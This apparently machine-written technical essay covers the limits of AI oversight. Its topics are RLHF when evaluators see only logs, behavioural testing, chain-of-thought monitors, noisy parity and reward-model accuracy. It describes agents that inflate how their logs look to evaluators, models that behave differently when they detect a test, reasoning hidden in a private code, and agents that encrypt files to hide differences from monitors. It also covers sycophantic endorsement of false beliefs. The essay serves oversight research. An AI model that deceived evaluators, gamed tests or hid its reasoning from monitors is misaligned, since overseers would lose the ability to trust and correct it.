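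They also prove more generally that when evaluators see only logs, standard RLHF favours the system whose logs look best to the evaluators, even with unlimited comparisons. If evaluators see everything, the difference in value between two outcomes can be calculated from how often they choose one over the other, but if they see only a log, the same calculation gives the value they expect from the log. A stronger reward model of the usual kind would not fix this, because it could predict every choice correctly and still have learned the wrong values.

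The system that looks best to evaluators may differ in two ways from the one that is best. In deceptive inflation, evaluators overestimate it more than they would the best system, which makes it look better. In overjustification, the system gives up real performance so that evaluators underestimate it less. In another task, for example, normal logging leaves no message when an installation succeeds, so a sceptical evaluator suspects that the agent skipped it. Training then favours a long, detailed log that the evaluator would rather not read.

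Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these problems occurs whenever the system that looks best is not truly best and the truly best system does not look best. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log. It also assumes that evaluators choose according to a simple formula, which Lang and colleagues consider optimistic about real people.

### What a model of the evaluator's beliefs can recover

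Developers can interpret the evaluator's choices better if they know what the evaluator believes on seeing each log. Lang and colleagues calculate that developers could then recover the value of every outcome, up to a constant and any changes that leave the expected value of every log the same.

Such changes are possible in the example with error messages, because a successful installation produces the same log whether the messages were on or off. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, we can raise the value of success with messages on by 2 and lower the value of success with them off by 2 without changing the average or any of the evaluator's choices. No amount of feedback can therefore determine the two values separately, and some of the values that fit the feedback would still favour switching the messages off.

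In the example with the detailed log, the feedback resolves the ambiguity by determining the value of every outcome, including skipping the installation. A run's value is the sum of the rewards for the states it passes through, and any change in those rewards would alter the expected value of at least one log. A log with no message still doesn't show whether the agent skipped the installation, so the two behaviours remain inseparable for anyone who has only the log. Training can improve because it applies the recovered values to what the agent actually did, which requires a fuller record than the evaluator had.

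Lang and colleagues compared the two approaches in four simulated settings. Standard training never found the best action, but training with a correct belief model found it in three. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the feedback in that setting was still ambiguous. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the belief model cause only small errors in the recovered values.

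It is hard to find out what real evaluators believe, because beliefs differ between people and can change. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities also changed their preferences. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) adds that belief models are of limited use in open-ended work because they depend on task-specific ground truth or measurable beliefs.

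*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), a follow-up to Lang and colleagues' paper, tries to make the approach more practical. It models evaluators' beliefs about features of the behaviour, such as whether code contains a security vulnerability, because evaluators don't form beliefs about every detail of a computer's state. Suppose an evaluator rates a working program 5, but −3 if they notice a vulnerability. The vulnerability is then worth −8 to them, and developers who know that a program contains one can subtract 8 from its rating even if the evaluator missed it. If evaluators never noticed any vulnerabilities, developers could not infer from the ratings how much evaluators cared about them.

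The follow-up also shows that a belief model doesn't have to be exact if it "covers" the true one, which roughly means it is rich enough to represent both the evaluator's beliefs and the actual behaviour. Standard RLHF in effect assumes that evaluators' beliefs are correct. When they aren't, this assumption doesn't cover the true beliefs, and training again recovers only how good the behaviour looks.

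### What finite testing can identify

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, makes a broader claim, that passing a finite set of behavioural tests cannot establish whether a system is aligned, meaning that it would behave as intended in every situation. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The testers observe only a finite set of interactions.
2. A system's behaviour can depend on signs that a test is under way.
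3. Two possible systems behave identically in every tested interaction but differently in others.

The proof depends almost entirely on the third assumption. If two systems behave identically in every test, they produce the same results, and no way of scoring those results can separate them. The proof doesn't need the second assumption, and the first makes the third easy to satisfy, since a finite set of answers is compatible with any answers to questions nobody asked. Likewise, no finite set of sums can rule out a pocket calculator making a mistake on an untested one. People still trust calculators, partly because engineers know how they work.

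The theorem's relevance to a real system depends on which rivals training could plausibly produce, and the theorem gives no probabilities for them. Santos-Grueiro describes the result as conditional rather than universal. He also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation. The model behaved differently when the prompt only implied this. The experiment shows that such a system can exist, but he built this one deliberately, and less explicit tests exposed the difference. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces anything similar.

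The theorem limits what testers can infer about situations they haven't observed. It doesn't show that good and bad behaviour look alike to a detector. The two systems differ only outside the tests, and a monitor that sees them in ordinary use might easily tell them apart.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much a system's behaviour can differ between tests and ordinary use:

TV between the two behaviours ≤ √(2 × I)

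Here I measures, in natural-logarithm units, how much the information available to the system reveals about whether it is in a test. If I is 0, the behaviour has the same distribution in both settings. If I is 0.02, the TV is at most 0.2. If the system can always tell which setting it is in, I is 0.69 and the formula gives a limit above 1, which is uninformative because TV never exceeds 1. If the testers' classifier fails to distinguish test prompts from real ones, that doesn't establish that I is small, because the classifier may be weak.

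The operator can also solve this problem with a late coin toss, by letting the system do real work and choosing sessions for review at random after they have ended. Nothing the system observed during a session could depend on that later choice, so I is 0 by design. If reviewers who can reliably recognise bad behaviour find none in 3,000 independent sessions, the operator can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 0.1% of sessions of that kind. The operator doesn't have to rule out every rival system to reach this conclusion, but it doesn't show how the system would behave on new kinds of task.

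Other impossibility results concern the limits of computation. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof by Agarwal that checking an alignment property over all possible inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward neural networks, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. For systems that can run any program, no method can always give an answer. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no universal procedure can certify safe behaviour without errors, without gaps and with a practical amount of computation. These are worst-case results about all possible systems, and they don't imply that safe and unsafe systems give the overseer the same input. The evidence may be present in a system's code or weights but take too much computation to extract.

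## When the difference is there but no feasible classifier finds it

Good and bad behaviour can give an overseer clearly different inputs even when no detector that people could feasibly find and run can tell them apart. Encryption is the familiar example. The problem of learning parity with noise is closer to the overseer's situation, because its data look like an ordinary set of labelled cases.

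### Learning parity with noise

Suppose each input consists of 1,000 yes-or-no facts, all equally likely to be true or false, and a hidden subset determines the label. An input is bad if an odd number of facts in the subset are true, and good otherwise. Random noise then flips 10% of the labels. A detector that applied this rule to the correct subset would err only on the flipped labels, so the Bayes error is 10%. The classes are equally common, so the TV is 0.8.

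An overseer who doesn't know the subset has to learn it from labelled cases. In principle, 3,000 cases are enough, because the true subset predicts about 90% of their labels and almost certainly no other subset predicts even 85%. But there are 2^1000 subsets, far too many to try.

A detector that finds only part of the subset does no better than guessing, because any group of facts that leaves out even one member of the subset is independent of the label. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a related result. Algorithms that learn from averages over many cases, rather than from individual cases, need exponentially many averages or exponentially precise ones to learn parities. Neural-network training also relies largely on averages, so it will probably fail here.

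Without the noise, each labelled case gives an equation about which facts belong to the subset, and a computer can quickly solve slightly more than 1,000 such equations. With noise, a single wrong label can make the whole solution wrong. The overseer could keep drawing sets of 1,000 cases until every label in a set is right, but the chance of this for any one set is 0.9^1000, less than one in 10^45.

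Better methods exist, but none is close to practical for long inputs. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that the running time of the best ones grows exponentially with the noise rate times the input length, or slightly more slowly if the number of cases is astronomical. Nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible, but *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (Mao, 2026) reports a widespread conjecture that the problem stays hard even when the noise rate is only about 1/√n for inputs of length n, which is roughly 3% for an input of 1,000 facts.

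### Statistical and computational indistinguishability

Two distributions are statistically indistinguishable if their TV is zero or nearly zero, so that no test can tell them apart. They are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient test does noticeably better than guessing. Statistical indistinguishability implies computational indistinguishability, but the reverse isn't true. For example, a pseudorandom generator that stretches a random 200-bit seed into a 1,000-bit string can produce at most 2^200 of the 2^1000 possible strings, so the TV between its output and true randomness is almost 1. Yet cryptographers believe that good generators pass every efficient test.

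Noisy parity creates the same difficulty for anyone analysing a dataset because, as Aggarwal and colleagues explain, telling its labels from coin tosses is known to be as hard as finding the hidden subset. If the conjecture is right, no feasible analysis of the labelled cases, whether by learning curves, Bayes error estimators or trained detectors, can distinguish a Bayes error of 10% from one of 50%. The 3,000 cases here do contain the answer, unlike the small sample from a trillion inputs whose labels were each fixed by one coin toss, but nobody can feasibly extract it.

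Once somebody knows the hidden subset, a very short program can classify every future case. Other problems stay hard with each new case. For example, the input might be the product of two large primes, and the label might depend on a digit of the smaller one. The product determines the label, but the overseer has to factor a new number each time.

### From mutual information to usable information

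Mutual information measures how much an input reveals about a label, assuming unlimited computation. It uses cross-entropy loss (log loss for short), with base-2 logarithms so that the result is in bits:

mutual information = lowest log loss without the input − lowest log loss with it

With balanced labels, a predictor that can't see the input does best by always answering "50%", which gives a loss of 1 bit. If a report can take three forms, seeing which form it takes lowers the loss to about 0.95 bits, so the mutual information between input and label is 0.05 bits. For noisy parity, the mutual information is 0.53 bits. It is zero exactly when good and bad behaviour are inseparable.

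According to the data-processing inequality, no calculation on the input can raise its mutual information with the label. This is because a detector that can compute anything could process the original input itself, then do whatever another detector would do with the processed version.

Real detectors have limited computing power, so this argument fails for them. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, therefore define usable information with the same subtraction, but take both losses from the best detector in a given family of models. Processing the data beforehand can raise the usable information if the family can't do that processing itself. For example, decrypting a message raises it for a language model that can read plain text but can't break codes.

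Similarly, in an earlier example, a report was inaccurate when its claim about a test run did not match the log, and a linear classifier could not compare the two.

| What the detector receives | Mutual information | Usable by linear classifiers | Usable by small decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| The claim and the log | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| The claim, the log and whether they agree | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

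Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, use this measure to define how difficult a dataset is for a given model. They fine-tune one copy of the model on the texts and labels, and another on the same labels with the text left blank. The difference in their log losses on fresh cases estimates the usable information. Ethayarajh and colleagues found 0.724 bits of usable information for BERT, an older language model, in the hate-speech tweets that Zhang and colleagues later tested. When they deleted everything except 50 potentially offensive words, 0.490 bits remained, so those words alone provided about two thirds of what BERT could use.

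Usable information is easier to estimate than the Bayes error. Xu and colleagues prove that if the family is not too complex, the estimate's error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of cases. But a value near zero applies only to the family tested, and a larger family may extract much more.

The measured usable information can also fall below the value given by the definition. A neural network of moderate size can compute the parity of any given subset, so noisy parity holds 0.53 bits of usable information for networks of that size. But training would almost certainly not find the right network, so the measured value would be close to zero. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a definition that would close this gap by restricting the family to models that a given training procedure can reach.

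### More reasoning time and smaller questions

The notes a judge writes before its verdict add no mutual information with the label, because they depend only on the input and on random choices unrelated to the label. But the notes can contain intermediate results that the judge could not have computed in one step, so they can raise the usable information. If the judge looks something up or runs a program on files outside its input, it has new evidence, and its notes can then add mutual information too.

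Dividing a question into smaller ones can have the same effect. An overseer checking whether a report is accurate can ask which tests the report mentions, which tests appear in the log, and whether the two lists match. This is probably part of why the procedure in Yang and colleagues' study helped GPT-6 Astra catch more unfaithful claims with the same reports and records. Nobody knows a useful way to divide noisy parity into smaller questions.

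An experiment by Finzi and colleagues shows how much the number of steps can matter. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells, each on or off, after 48 steps of a simple rule. At each step, a cell's new state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The starting row fixes the final row, so the lowest possible error is zero. The models quickly learned rule 15 and kept improving on rule 54, but they made no progress on rule 30, even though a program that applies the rule directly needs only 64 × 48 = 3,072 cell updates.

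In a separate test, a model did learn to predict eight steps of rule 30. Such a model could in principle cover all 48 steps by writing out five intermediate rows. Working back from the final row to the starting one was harder for the model, even over eight steps. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* presents rule 30 as a likely one-way function, one that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) apply similar ideas to monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They prove that access to the reasoning can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2I), where I is the mutual information, in natural-logarithm units, between the reasoning and the behaviour given the prompt. If I is 0.005, the gain is at most 10 percentage points. A large I doesn't guarantee that a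 real monitor gains anything from the reasoning.

They divide a real monitor's shortfall into an information gap and an elicitation error. An information gap arises when the monitor misjudges what the reasoning will lead the model to do. An elicitation error arises when the monitor would fail to recognise bad behaviour even if it knew the model's output. A larger monitor or more computation per case can reduce the elicitation error. An information gap can occur even when all the evidence is there, for instance if the model reasons in a private code. A copy of the model has no such gap when it acts as the monitor, because it interprets the code exactly as the original does.

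### Hints, keys and plateaus

A hint can show that evidence is present even when no detector has found it. Suppose an overseer has the full text of a program and wants to know whether any input of up to 100 characters makes it crash. The text determines the answer, but searching the possible inputs may be impractical. If someone supplies an input that causes a crash, the overseer can confirm it by running the program once.

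The hint must not reveal the label by itself. If a reviewer who knows the truth highlights a line only in false reports, a detector can succeed just by detecting the highlighting. A safe hint is either something a person could work out from the input alone or a key that is the same for all cases, such as the hidden subset in noisy parity.

A successful hint rules out inseparability, but it doesn't show that finding the evidence unaided is infeasible. To show that, the overseer needs another argument, such as that a good detector would also solve a problem experts believe to be hard. Such beliefs can change. In November 2026, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice-based encryption, which cryptographers had expected to withstand quantum computers. An independent researcher said in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that the result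 was a surprise in theory. In practice, the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. Knodel (2026) notes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that weakening a hardness assumption doesn't necessarily break the systems that rely on it.

More labels will end a plateau caused by too little data, without any change in the method. But for some hard problems, even unlimited labels don't help. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) discusses noisy parity with a small hidden subset. If the subset contains 3 of 1,000 facts, a computer can check all 166 million possible subsets. If it contains 10, there are about 2.6 × 10^23, and checking them all at a billion per second would take eight million years. Faster methods exist, but the time needed by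 every known one grows steeply with the size of the subset, however many labels are available.

In other problems, extra data can replace computation, so the two kinds of plateau are hard to tell apart. Mao studies a version of noisy parity in which only k of the n facts are true in each input. With unlimited computation, the number of cases required grows in proportion to n, but known efficient methods need a number that grows as n^(k/2). For n = 1,000 and k = 4, ignoring constants, unlimited computation requires 1,000 cases and the efficient methods require a million. An overseer with 50,000 cases might see a plateau that more labels would eventually end, even though the existing cases already determine the answer. Computation can also replace data, but when k is 4, halving the number of cases roughly squares the running time of Mao's algorithm.

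### Are trained systems like puzzles?

People designed encryption to be hard to break, and a partial solution to noisy parity predicts no better than guessing. Agents' reports, however, are by-products of training, and detectors for ordinary text usually improve gradually as they get larger or reason for longer. Anwar and colleagues also expect elicitation error to cause most monitoring failures at present, because current language models have little ability to hide messages in their reasoning.

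But a problem can be hard even if nobody designed it to be. The rule in the rule 30 experiment fits in one line. Mao cites evidence that the data in ordinary statistical problems, such as finding communities in a network, can also contain information that efficient methods can't extract. Much of this evidence comes from showing that one broad class of tests fails, and this method has known exceptions.

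An agent or developer could also hide the difference deliberately, which may take far less work than detecting it. An agent that can run programs can encrypt a file with standard software, without learning a code during training. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer could build a model with properties that no efficient test reveals.

An overseer also has much less time and computation than a code-breaker. If checking a change to a program takes an expert a day, the check is infeasible for a monitor that has ten seconds per case, even though it isn't hard by cryptographic standards. Finzi and colleagues suggest that modest differences in available computation may matter in machine learning even where they are unimportant in cryptography. So when detectors fail on ordinary reports, the cause is more likely to be a weak detector or too little time or computation than a problem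 as hard as noisy parity, unless the overseer has a specific reason to suspect one, such as an agent that writes encrypted files.

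## Reward models trained on human preferences

Unlike a detector for faked work, which predicts whether something happened, a reward model trained on preferences predicts a judgement. Each label records which of two answers to the same prompt a person chose. People who read the same pair may choose differently, which limits how well any model can predict their choices. They may also agree on the worse answer, in which case a reward model can predict their choices well but still be a poor guide to quality.

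### The Bradley-Terry model and its ceiling

Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a reward and turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = reward of A − reward of B

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training method, in which the developer adjusts the reward model to minimise its cross-entropy loss, with the chosen answer as the correct label. The loss depends only on the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change it.

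The best possible predictor always picks the answer with the higher true reward. It is right as often as raters choose that answer:

| Reward gap | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

If half the pairs in a test set have a gap of 0.5 and half have a gap of 2, the ceiling is 75%. A reward model that scores 75% on this set cannot improve, but the same score would be poor if every gap were 3. Nobody observes the true gaps, and the gaps a reward model produces reflect only what it has learned. To find the ceiling, an overseer needs several people to label the same pairs.

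### What rater agreement implies

If a share p of raters prefers answer A, two random raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)² and disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). This disagreement rate equals the error of the nearest-neighbour method with unlimited data, so the same bounds on the Bayes error apply.

Suppose two raters agree on 73% of pairs, about the rate that OpenAI reported in 2022 for the people who labelled training data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Two extreme cases fit this figure:

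- Raters are unanimous on some pairs and toss a coin on the rest. They disagree on half of the coin tosses, so 54% of pairs must be coin tosses. The best accuracy is 46% + 27% = 73%.
- All pairs are equally hard. Solving p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73 gives p = 0.84, so the best accuracy is 84%.

The ceiling is therefore at least as high as the agreement rate. A reward model can predict a rater's choice better than another rater's choice does, because the model can learn what most raters choose, while each rater's choice is partly random.

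Having four raters judge each pair narrows the range, because they split two against two on about 20% of pairs in the first case and 11% in the second, and 1,000 pairs are enough to tell these rates apart. Three raters are not enough, because all three agree on 59.5% of pairs in both cases. The calculation assumes that raters judge independently and come from the same population as the people whose choices the reward model has to predict.

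Raters can also record how much better an answer is. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe an existing method that converts four grades of preference into probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. If these were correct and the grades equally common, the ceiling on accuracy would be 80%, but the method's developers chose the numbers by hand. Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn the boundaries between grades from the data, and their predictions fall within one grade of the rater's in about 85% of new cases. Grades don't replace a second rater, because one rater can find an answer much better when others don't.

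### Random disagreement and divided values

Suppose 60% of raters choose the longer of two answers. This could be because each rater has a 60% chance of choosing it each time, or because 60% of raters always want more detail and 40% always want less. In both cases, two different raters agree 52% of the time, and a model that sees only the answers can predict at most 60% of choices.

An overseer can separate these causes by asking the same people again after they have forgotten their first choice. Wavering raters repeat that choice 52% of the time, while raters with fixed tastes always repeat it. If tastes are fixed, a model that is also given each rater's taste can predict every choice, so the 60% ceiling comes from leaving out that input.

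When raters hold different values, their combined preferences can also fail to fit the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose one third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of rewards can represent this cycle. A reward model must rank the answers in a single order, which predicts at most 56% of choices, but a judge that compares both answers directly can predict 67%.

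In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) looked for differences in people's values in 10,794 votes from LMArena, a website where people enter prompts and compare two models' answers. They selected creative and everyday requests that don't require technical accuracy. Users named a winner in 78.8% of cases, but two other people who checked a sample of 50 found both answers acceptable in more than 92% of them.

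The researchers then had GPT-4o suggest criteria that would favour each answer, and sorted all the criteria into two clusters by meaning. The clusters matched the split between winning and losing answers almost no better than chance, scoring 0.001 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Some users preferred detailed answers and others concise ones. Jia and colleagues conclude that people have no unified preferences on subjective requests.

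This conclusion is probably too strong. The clustering method did not use information about which answers had won, and it may have grouped the criteria by subject or genre, so it is a weak detector of any shared preference. One reward model correctly predicted up to 69.4% of held-out votes from the same data using only the prompts and answers, so users must have some preferences in common. Each comparison also has only one vote, so there is no way to tell from the data whether users would repeat their own choices.

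Jia and colleagues also trained reward models that receive a criterion along with the answers, and the best was 97.27% accurate. In this test, the correct answer is the one GPT-4o wrote the criterion for, even if the user voted for the other. The result therefore shows that a model can match criteria to answers, but not how well it would predict votes from criteria that users had written themselves.

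### Shared bias and sycophancy

Suppose users state a false belief and 90% of raters prefer an answer that endorses it to one that corrects it. The reward model that best predicts the raters' choices scores the false answer higher every time. Its accuracy is 90% and two raters agree 82% of the time, but neither figure reveals that the model favors false answers.

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's false beliefs. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse how raters can cause it. They assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can take any form, which rules out a weak detector. For each pair of an endorsing and a correcting answer, let p be the probability that raters choose the endorsing one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds of that choice, log(p / (1 − p)), equals the endorsing answer's reward minus the correcting answer's.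 They prove that if raters follow this formula, endorsing answers get the higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds is positive.

Counting votes can give a different result from comparing average rewards. Suppose raters compare one endorsing answer with ten corrections. They prefer the endorsing answer to each of nine corrections 60% of the time, but to the tenth, an excellent one, only 1% of the time. The endorsing answer wins 54% of all comparisons. But its log-odds of winning are 0.41 against each of the nine and −4.60 against the tenth, an average of about −0.09, so the corrections have the higher average reward.

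To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user pushes a wrong belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers endorsing the belief and 64 correcting it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the endorsing answers had the higher average score. They then had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers to choose from grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where endorsing answers had scored higher and decreased on the others.

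These scores come from reward models, so they don't establish what raters prefer. A reward model that can't identify the right answer may also favour endorsement, so the 30–40% could reflect weak detection as well as rater bias. Raters' choices on the same pairs would help separate these causes. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier evidence that raters tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after adjusting for truthfulness. They conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as happens on LMArena, because a user with a false belief may reward answers that agree with it.

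### A claimed error floor

Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, makes a more general claim, that any system that learns only from human signals keeps a minimum amount of extra error, however large it grows. His main theorem has three assumptions:

1. Everything the learner finds out about the truth comes through human signals.
2. With enough data, training finds a model that fits those signals as well as possible.
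3. Every such model has a true error that exceeds the lowest possible by at least some fixed positive amount.

The theorem concludes that the learner keeps at least this much extra error. The conclusion follows, but the third assumption already contains it.

The third assumption holds when raters share a bias, such as the one towards endorsement, but not when their mistakes are random. If raters pick the better answer 70% of the time on every pair, the model that best fits their choices always picks the better answer, so it has no extra error. Rodriguez Dominguez still lists random labelling noise as one source of the floor.

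He also derives the floor in six mathematical frameworks, with mixed success. The information-theoretic version limits how much a human signal reveals about one case, but a learner combines many signals and sees the input of each new case. In the RLHF version, he claims that a rater bias that varies between policies always reduces true performance. This is false if, for example, an honest answer is worth 1, a dishonest one is worth 0, and raters overvalue the dishonest one by 0.5, because the honest answer still scores higher. The causal version is more convincing. If people respond to some inputs in the same way whichever answer is true, their feedback can't show which answer is true, as when evaluators see only part of what an agent did.

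The experiments don't establish a floor either. Rodriguez Dominguez trained three small language models on 1,000 pairs of human preferences and tested them on 300. The models correctly predicted between 39.9% and 44.1% of choices, and the best combinations with scores from another small model reached between 44.0% and 46.5%. Random guessing would get 50%. The standard error with 300 pairs is about 2.9 points, so bad luck is unlikely to explain 39.9%. The set-up may have a fault, such as reversed labels or tied scores counted as errors, and planting an easy signal would help find it.

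Accuracy also kept improving with more data. The three models scored between 34.9% and 37.3% after training on 2,000 pairs, and between 43.7% and 45.7% after 16,000. With 8,000 pairs, all three did slightly better without the other model's scores than with them. These results fit weak or faulty detectors at least as well as they fit a floor. In a further test on maths problems, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 100% when Rodriguez Dominguez replaced the human-trained score with a check of whether the solution matched the answer key.

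### Limits from finitely many comparisons

Even with sound labels, more comparisons can bring such slow gains that they look like a floor. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives a limit on how much M comparisons can improve a system's answers. In its model, the true rewards of all possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a share p of the answers is relevant to any given prompt. Compared with choosing answers without feedback, the average gain in reward is at most

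σ × √(2 × log(1 + 2pM))

M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. The best of many draws from a bell curve improves only slowly with more draws. If p is 1%, the limit is 3.3σ with 10,000 comparisons and 4.5σ with a million, so 100 times as much data raises it by only about 37%. The limit is the same whether the labels are noise-free or follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

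The gain also can't exceed σ × √(2K), where K measures how far training moves the system from its original behaviour (the Kullback-Leibler divergence, in natural-logarithm units). Letting K grow much beyond log(pM) brings no further benefit and risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

The derivation treats rewards as independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models generalise between similar answers, but the predicted relationship with the amount of data still accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments.

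### Scores on checkable answers and on matters of taste

RewardBench 2 tests reward models mostly on answers that have a clear standard of correctness. In most of the benchmark, a reward model must pick the one correct answer from four, so random guessing scores 25%. The model with the highest average, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1%. The table compares it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model used as a judge.

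| Task | Source of the labels | Skywork | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Two language models that agree | 84.6% | 75.5% |
| Precise instructions | Programs that check the text | 66.3% | 61.9% |
| Maths | Majority vote, then a manual check | 77.6% | 89.8% |
| Safety | Written criteria and human review | 96.7% | 88.1% |
| Staying on topic | Wrong answers made by altering the prompt | 98.4% | 80.5% |

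The precise instructions include rules such as "Answer without the letter u". A short program can check this without error, so the Bayes error is practically zero, yet the highest score among the leading models was 66.3%. These reward models are therefore weak detectors. The Skywork model is also a weak detector in maths, where Gemini scored 12 points higher. The models compared date from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may do better, although *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still reported a top score of 84% in June 2026.

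Viswanathan and colleagues also point out that accuracy on pairs with a clear winner doesn't show how a reward model treats equally good answers. When they asked for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, an earlier Skywork model gave Novak Djokovic a reward of −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both had won titles. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 18 would mean that practically every rater preferred Djokovic. Farah also scored below Jack Sock, who hadn't won a title there that year. If the training labels contain arbitrary preferences like these that follow a pattern, a reward model can learn them and predict raters' choices better without judging quality any better.

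Reward models' scores vary much less on matters of taste. Jia and colleagues tested seven models that scored between 59.0% and 84.1% on RewardBench 2. On the LMArena votes, where guessing gives 50%, the same models scored between 60.0% and 68.7%. Disagreement among users could explain this narrow range by capping accuracy near 70%, and would also fit WorldPM's flat results on subjective tests. However, the seven models may share a weakness, since they all have 3 to 8 billion parameters and build on Llama or Qwen.

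Ying, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, show how easily low scores can make preferences look unpredictable. They collected 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, removed texts with factual or serious grammatical errors, and avoided pairs with large differences in length. Reward models that directly output a score averaged 52.7% accuracy, and general-purpose judges averaged 53.9%. The researchers describe both averages as indistinguishable from chance. Two of the eight results behind the first average come from different models but match in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

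Accuracy varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. One of the direct scorers reached 62.6% on the 1,200 English pairs, almost nine standard errors above chance. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, from the family Chen and colleagues trained to reason as judges, reached 81.8%. The English preferences are therefore largely predictable, and most of the other models were weak detectors.

Ying and colleagues credit reasoning for the success, but two other RM-R1 models, which also reason, scored only 50.3% to 62.6%. OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose reasoning model, scored 48.1% on the English pairs. The best model may also have used length as a shortcut. Length varied about three times as much among the preferred English texts as among the rejected ones, so an unusually long text was more likely to be a preferred one. Testing a detector that uses only length would show how much of the 81.8% this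 shortcut could explain.

Which tasks are harder can even depend on the detector. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models generalise across diverse preferences, includes tests of writing and reasoning. A Skywork model that outputs a score did slightly better on writing than on reasoning (67.7% against 65.9%), while a model that generates text before judging did better on reasoning than on writing (65.7% against 62.4%). *RMGAP* suggests that differences in formatting and phrasing between the long writing samples, which average 1,454 tokens, distract the second kind of model.

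## Testing whether a new observation adds information

When the overseer's inputs limit every detector, the overseer needs another source of evidence, or observation channel, such as an execution log. Channels take money to build and time to read, and some only repeat information the overseer already has. The overseer can test a new channel on a few thousand labelled cases before relying on it.

### What a channel has to separate

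In Mahran's theory, an observer can't distinguish cases in the same cell, but a group of observers can distinguish two cases if at least one member can. Adding a monitor therefore helps the group distinguish more cases exactly when it separates two cases that no existing monitor can distinguish. For example, an observer that reads only whether the reasoning is valid could join the judge that reads only the final answer of a worked solution. Together they distinguish all 20 possible solutions, whereas more verdicts from the first judge would add no distinctions.

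Separating cases is not enough, because the difference must also have something to do with the label. A channel that records the time of day splits many cells, but it is useless if agents fake work equally often at all hours. Conditional mutual information measures what a channel adds for a detector with unlimited computation:

information added = lowest log loss with the existing input − lowest log loss with the existing input and the channel

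The information a channel adds is zero exactly when its values have the same distribution in good and bad cases that share the same existing input. How well a channel predicts the label on its own is a poor guide to how much it adds. A copy of the report predicts the label as well as the report does, but adds nothing to it. In the exclusive-or example, the log of test runs predicted nothing by itself, but combined with the agent's claim it determined the label in every case.

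### Adding a check to the three-form report

Suppose the overseer adds an automatic check to the three-form report. The check fires on 70% of faked work and 30% of honest work, whichever form the report takes. For each kind of work, we can therefore multiply the probability of the report's form by the probability of the check's result.

| Form | Check | Share of honest reports | Share of faked reports | Errors of the best rule, as a share of all reports |
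|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fires | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.090 |
| A | Silent | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.060 |
| B | Fires | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.045 |
| B | Silent | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| C | Fires | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| C | Silent | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.035 |

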